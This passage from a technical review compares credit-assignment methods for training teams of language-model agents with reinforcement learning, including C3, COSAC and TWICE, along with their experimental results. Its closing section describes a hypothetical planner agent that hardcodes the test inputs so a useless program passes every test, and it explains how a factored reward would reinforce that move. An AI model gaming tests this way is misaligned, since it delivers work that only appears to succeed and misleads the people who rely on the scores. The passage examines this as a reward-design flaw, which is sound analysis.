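The results are mixed here too. In a team with two different models, SEPO scored higher than the team reward on AMC23 (82.5% against 72.5%) but lower on another set, Minerva Math (25.4% against 27.9%). Li and colleagues present SEPO as an empirical method with no theoretical guarantee.

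### Replacing one message

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose C3, a method that compares a message with other messages the same agent could have written. C3 restores the team to its state just before the message, samples alternatives from the agent, and lets the later agents continue from each one until the team gets a final score. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the alternatives.

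In the main experiment, a Reasoner writes two plans for each problem, and an Actor writes four solutions for each plan. If three of the first plan's solutions and one of the second's are right, the plans get credits of 0.5 and −0.5. The program also compares each solution with the other three for the same plan, so each right solution for the first plan gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the wrong one gets −1. This procedure takes ten messages, whereas eight separate runs of both agents would take 16.

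C3 subtracts an average that does not depend on the message being judged, and its scores include the later agents' reactions. With enough continuations, the credit therefore ranks an agent's messages by their effect on expected G. Chen and colleagues criticise methods that remove an agent, because the next agent must then work from an input it would rarely see in practice. They also prove that the resulting error is the same for every message the removed agent could have sent. The error can distort comparisons between agents but does not change the ranking of one agent's messages, so removal can still be factored.

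C3's credit was quite accurate in the two-agent team. With four continuations per alternative, its rankings correlated at 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh continuations. Rankings from two sets of 16 correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29, which fits the critics' poor performance in the wildfire simulation.

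Ranking the first agent's messages was much harder in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for these messages into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, although each message had the same number of continuations.

Most of this drop occurred because the messages' true values varied less. Their variance fell from 0.077 with two agents to 0.003 with ten, while the variance from sampling only about doubled, from 0.023 to 0.049. The first agent in the longest chain had very little effect on the final answer. Ranking its messages as reliably as in the two-agent team would require roughly 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of two.

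Training with C3 raised accuracy on MATH500 to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, and 69.3% for MAPPO. These results are stronger evidence than the CCPO results because they are averages over five training runs, with the same number of scored answers for each method. But the agents could write only 512 tokens (word fragments) per message. With a limit of 2,048, a partly different set of tests and only one training run per method, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2. On two sets of easier problems, C3 and MAGRPO scored almost the same.

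### Estimating the counterfactual from a fitted model

Re-running the team is expensive if each score requires a long test or a human judgement. COSAC, from Deshmukh and colleagues, needs no extra scores. It extends the aristocrat utility to teams that act in order. If R is the team's score and a_1 to a_k are the actions of the first k agents, agent k's credit is

E[R | a_1, …, a_k] − E[R | a_1, …, a_{k−1}].

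The second term is the expected score before agent k acts, averaged over its possible actions and the later agents' responses. It cannot depend on the action agent k takes.

To estimate both terms, the program fits a simple formula for R to the scored runs, with one number for each action of each agent. It then samples what the later agents would do and uses the formula to predict the scores. Since messages are free text, the program first groups similar ones and treats each group as one action.

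In one run on a multiple-choice science question, four agents answered A, D, D and A, and the right answer was A. MAGRPO, which uses a team reward, gave each agent a signal of −0.016, while COSAC gave them individual credits of 0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and 0.138.

The estimated credit may not be factored even though the exact credit is, because the formula used to estimate it can be wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with two agents that each choose one of four numbers and score 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. This score can't be described as a sum of separate contributions from each agent. With the simple formula, COSAC's average shortfall from the best score during training was 0.144, worse than MAGRPO's 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084. The designer therefore has to know roughly which agents' choices interact, and the number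 of these terms grows quickly with the size of the team.

In simpler simulations with known scores, COSAC improved relative to MAGRPO as teams grew, as the theory of learnability predicts. COSAC's shortfall was larger than MAGRPO's with two agents (0.125 against 0.116) but smaller with ten (0.102 against 0.125).

The evidence from language models is more limited. Researchers trained four small agents on ten science questions, one at a time, and scored them on the same questions. COSAC averaged 0.721 during training, compared with 0.663 for MAGRPO, when the score required the agents to agree on the right answer. MAGRPO finished slightly higher, at 0.922 against 0.903, when each right answer counted separately.

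In a programming test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked on ten tasks. COSAC's average score during training was 0.948, against 0.867 for MAGRPO, but a single task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the gain. On the other nine tasks, COSAC's average was higher on three, lower on four and the same on two. The two methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 runs.

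COSAC also learned faster, but did not reach a higher final reward, when five simulated robots placed blocks on a beam that had to stay level. With random errors in the placements, its final reward was 0.977, compared with 0.980 for MAGRPO and 0.989 for a variant that corrects for earlier agents' updates. This is expected because a difference utility mainly reduces noise and leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, so there is little left to gain once all the agents have learned the task.

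### What a counterfactual costs

C3 did worse than MAGRPO in the COSAC experiments, averaging 0.564 on the science questions with a score for agreement. The budget explains much of the difference from Chen and colleagues' results. Every re-run counted as a scored run, so C3 had only two original runs per update, while the other methods had eight. It also had only one alternative for each of the four agents, which gives a very noisy comparison. Re-running is a better choice when teams have few agents and runs are easy to score, as with maths answers that a program can check.

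A re-run is also valid only if the program can restore everything that affects the outcome. Suppose an agent books the last seat on a flight, and the program then re-runs the team from the text of the conversation with a different message. The flight is now full, so the alternative message gets a low score even if it was better. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that if the log omits some of the relevant state, the text, actions and scores may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Even without outside tools, feeding the same text back into a model may not exactly reproduce its earlier internal state. Zhang therefore recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much they differ by chance.

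### Using the same random draws

Two runs of a language model can end differently because the model picks its words at random. Suppose a message makes no difference and the team is right half of the time either way. Two independent runs then disagree half of the time, and when they do, the message gets a credit of 1 or −1 when it should get 0.

In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise with a method called TWICE. The program records the random numbers used to choose each word and reuses them after the changed decision. If the change hardly affects the later word probabilities, the model writes the same words and the two runs tie. The wildfire simulation likewise replayed a step with the same random events.

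If ρ is the correlation that the shared draws create between the two outcomes, the variance of the credit falls to 1 − ρ times its value with independent draws. The average ρ was 0.57, so the variance fell to 43% of that value. The correlation doesn't change the average credit, so sharing draws improves learnability without affecting factoredness.

Surio and colleagues tested TWICE on a single agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. TWICE gave credit with the wrong sign for 6.9% of the decisions that mattered, compared with 21.7% for independent re-runs and 31.8% for GRPO's single score per run. The smaller model they trained answered 42.7% of questions correctly with TWICE, 40.3% with independent re-runs and 37.4% with GRPO. Both re-run methods generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but extra computation does not explain the gain, because GRPO with twice its usual number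 of runs reached 38.1%.

The method needs tools that give the same result each time, and no one has shown how well it works in a team. CCPO would be a natural test, because its solo answers currently add independent noise. But the correlation might be low, because removing the Thinker's whole message changes the Solver's input a great deal.

### Choosing useful remarks without training

Credit rules can also help a team of agents whose weights never change. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three GPT-5 agents discuss cases of rare diseases. The program assigned credit to each remark in 30 cases, turned the quarter with the most credit into written advice, and showed relevant pieces of it to the agents in later cases.

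Hu and colleagues compared three ways to divide the credit. The simplest, which they call naive, used ratings from a judge model. The second, the difference reward, compared the team's progress in a turn with and without an agent's remark. The third approximated the Shapley value.

| Credit rule | Right disease ranked first | Right disease in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Difference reward | 0.40 | 0.74 |
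| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The benchmark has 2,185 cases, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.01. A single GPT-5 agent also ranked the right disease first in 0.39 of cases. The result for the Shapley value is more informative. Hu and colleagues found that this method tended to select remarks that kept the discussion coherent and the specialists in agreement, and to give less credit to the few remarks that decided the diagnosis.

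### How AI companies reward their teams

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews research and company statements up to May 2026. Moonshot AI offers the clearest public example of a trained team. It reports using reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model's Agent Swarm, in which a coordinator directs up to 100 other agents. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had described products in which several agents work in parallel, but had not disclosed whether they trained the agents to coordinate.

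Only two of the 84 works in the review assign rewards to single messages, and C3 is the only one that explicitly estimates what would have happened with a different message. Seven reward a coordinator for how it organises the work, such as for the time saved by working in parallel. Such rewards can break factoredness in the same way as the bonus for sending on the channel. If speed is not part of G, a coordinator with a large enough bonus for saving time will split up a task that one agent would have done better.

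### When the team's score is wrong

All these methods take the team's score as G. Suppose a programming team has to pass three tests, and a genuine solution passes only two because of a small bug. The planner could instead suggest checking for the three test inputs and printing the expected outputs. That program would pass all three tests but be useless on any other input. C3 would correctly calculate that the suggestion raises the score by 1/3. A factored reward would train the planner to make the suggestion again, and higher learnability would only make it learn to do so sooner.

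Chen and colleagues therefore describe C3's credit as exact only for the final reward it is given. They add that a judge model's random errors increase the variance of the credit. Extra continuations can average out these errors, but not a consistent preference for, say, long or confident answers. In the programming example, the designer would have to change G, for instance by scoring the program on inputs the agents have not seen.
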